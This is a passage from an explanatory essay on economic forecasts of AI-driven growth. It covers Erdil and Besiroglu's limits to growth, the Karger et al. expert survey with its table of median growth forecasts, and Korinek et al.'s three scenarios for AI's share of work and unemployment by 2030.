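Customers could have the same effect as regulators if they insist that people do certain work. Computers have played better chess than any human for decades, but audiences still watch human tournaments, and many people may want a human therapist or nursery teacher. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that customers would want humans to do 5% to 10% of today's tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.7, output could still rise several thousandfold before these tasks stopped its growth.

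The 5% to 10% is a guess, and it could be too low if people came to value human work more as everything else became cheap. Restaurants with human waiters might become a luxury, as handmade furniture is now. Erdil and Besiroglu reply, more convincingly, that total output isn't the only thing that matters. A country whose people spend most of their money on services performed by other people could have slow measured growth and still multiply its production of chips, energy and weapons. Its rivals would worry about the weapons even if its measured growth was slow.

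These limits are correlated. If very capable AI is good at getting round obstacles, it will probably get round several of them, and if the elasticity is low, every remaining task becomes a bigger problem. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore warn against treating each objection as a separate chance of failure. They conclude that if AI can do nearly everything, growth of 30% a year by 2100 is about as likely as not, and that putting the chance below 20% is unreasonable.

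### What economists and forecasters expect

Few forecasters expect AI to transform growth soon. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* reports that large banks predict American growth of 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, down from 2.6% in 2026, because they expect spending on AI to rise more slowly. David Mericle of Goldman Sachs doesn't expect AI to displace workers faster until at least 2028. The Korea Times reports that Elon Musk expects growth of more than 4% in 2027, and that Dario Amodei has predicted 10% to 15% without giving a year.

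The banks were forecasting an economy with weak AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examined what people expected to happen if AI advanced much further. Its survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, included economists, AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public. In one scenario, "rapid" progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It can compress years of research into months or days, and its robots can help in any home or factory. It is also as cheap and reliable as people.

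The table gives the median forecasts of yearly American growth.

| Group | Number who answered | 2025–29, all things considered | 2045–49, all things considered | 2025–29, if progress is rapid | 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 64 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 47 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 35 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
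| Public | 261 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%. Even if progress is rapid, their median growth forecast is below the roughly 4% a year that Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives for the post-war boom in the United States. They were not certain of this, and their median estimate of the range for 2045–49 was 1% to 7%, compared with 2.3% to 9.3% for the AI specialists.

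The rapid scenario is close to strong AI, but it specifies only what AI can do, not how much people use it. That probably explains much of the gap between these forecasts and the growth models. If AI added 1.5 percentage points a year for 20 years, roughly the difference between 2% growth and the economists' 3.5%, output would end up about 35% higher than otherwise. In the ten-task economy, AI would need to take over only about 14% of the work to achieve that. So the economists must expect firms and governments to leave most of AI's abilities unused for decades, or the remaining tasks to limit growth far more than in that example.

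The sample is small. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 finished the survey and 121 met their criteria. Only two of the economists came from the group they classed as well known. The respondents took the survey seriously, spending about eight hours on it on average, and they were paid for their time. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed about long-run growth mainly because their views differed on what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less because their views differed on how fast AI would improve. Much of the disagreement might therefore remain even if models improve.

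Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, offer three scenarios for 2030 without saying how likely each one is.

| Scenario | Share of all work done by AI | Output compared with no AI | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% |

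The shares of work and the unemployment rates come from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario. The 8% figure depends on the model as well as the answers, because the public was not forecasting growth directly.

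In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030, which would double the economy about every five years. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes AI in this scenario as better than people at nearly every kind of knowledge work. Jones co-wrote both the paper containing this scenario and the one in which growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, so the contrast comes from different assumptions about how quickly AI takes over tasks. The model stops in 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics, so it can't show whether 15% growth would last once AI had taken over most cognitive work and the physical tasks remained. Peter McCrory, one of the economists who built the model, told Axios that the scenarios are "not predetermined".
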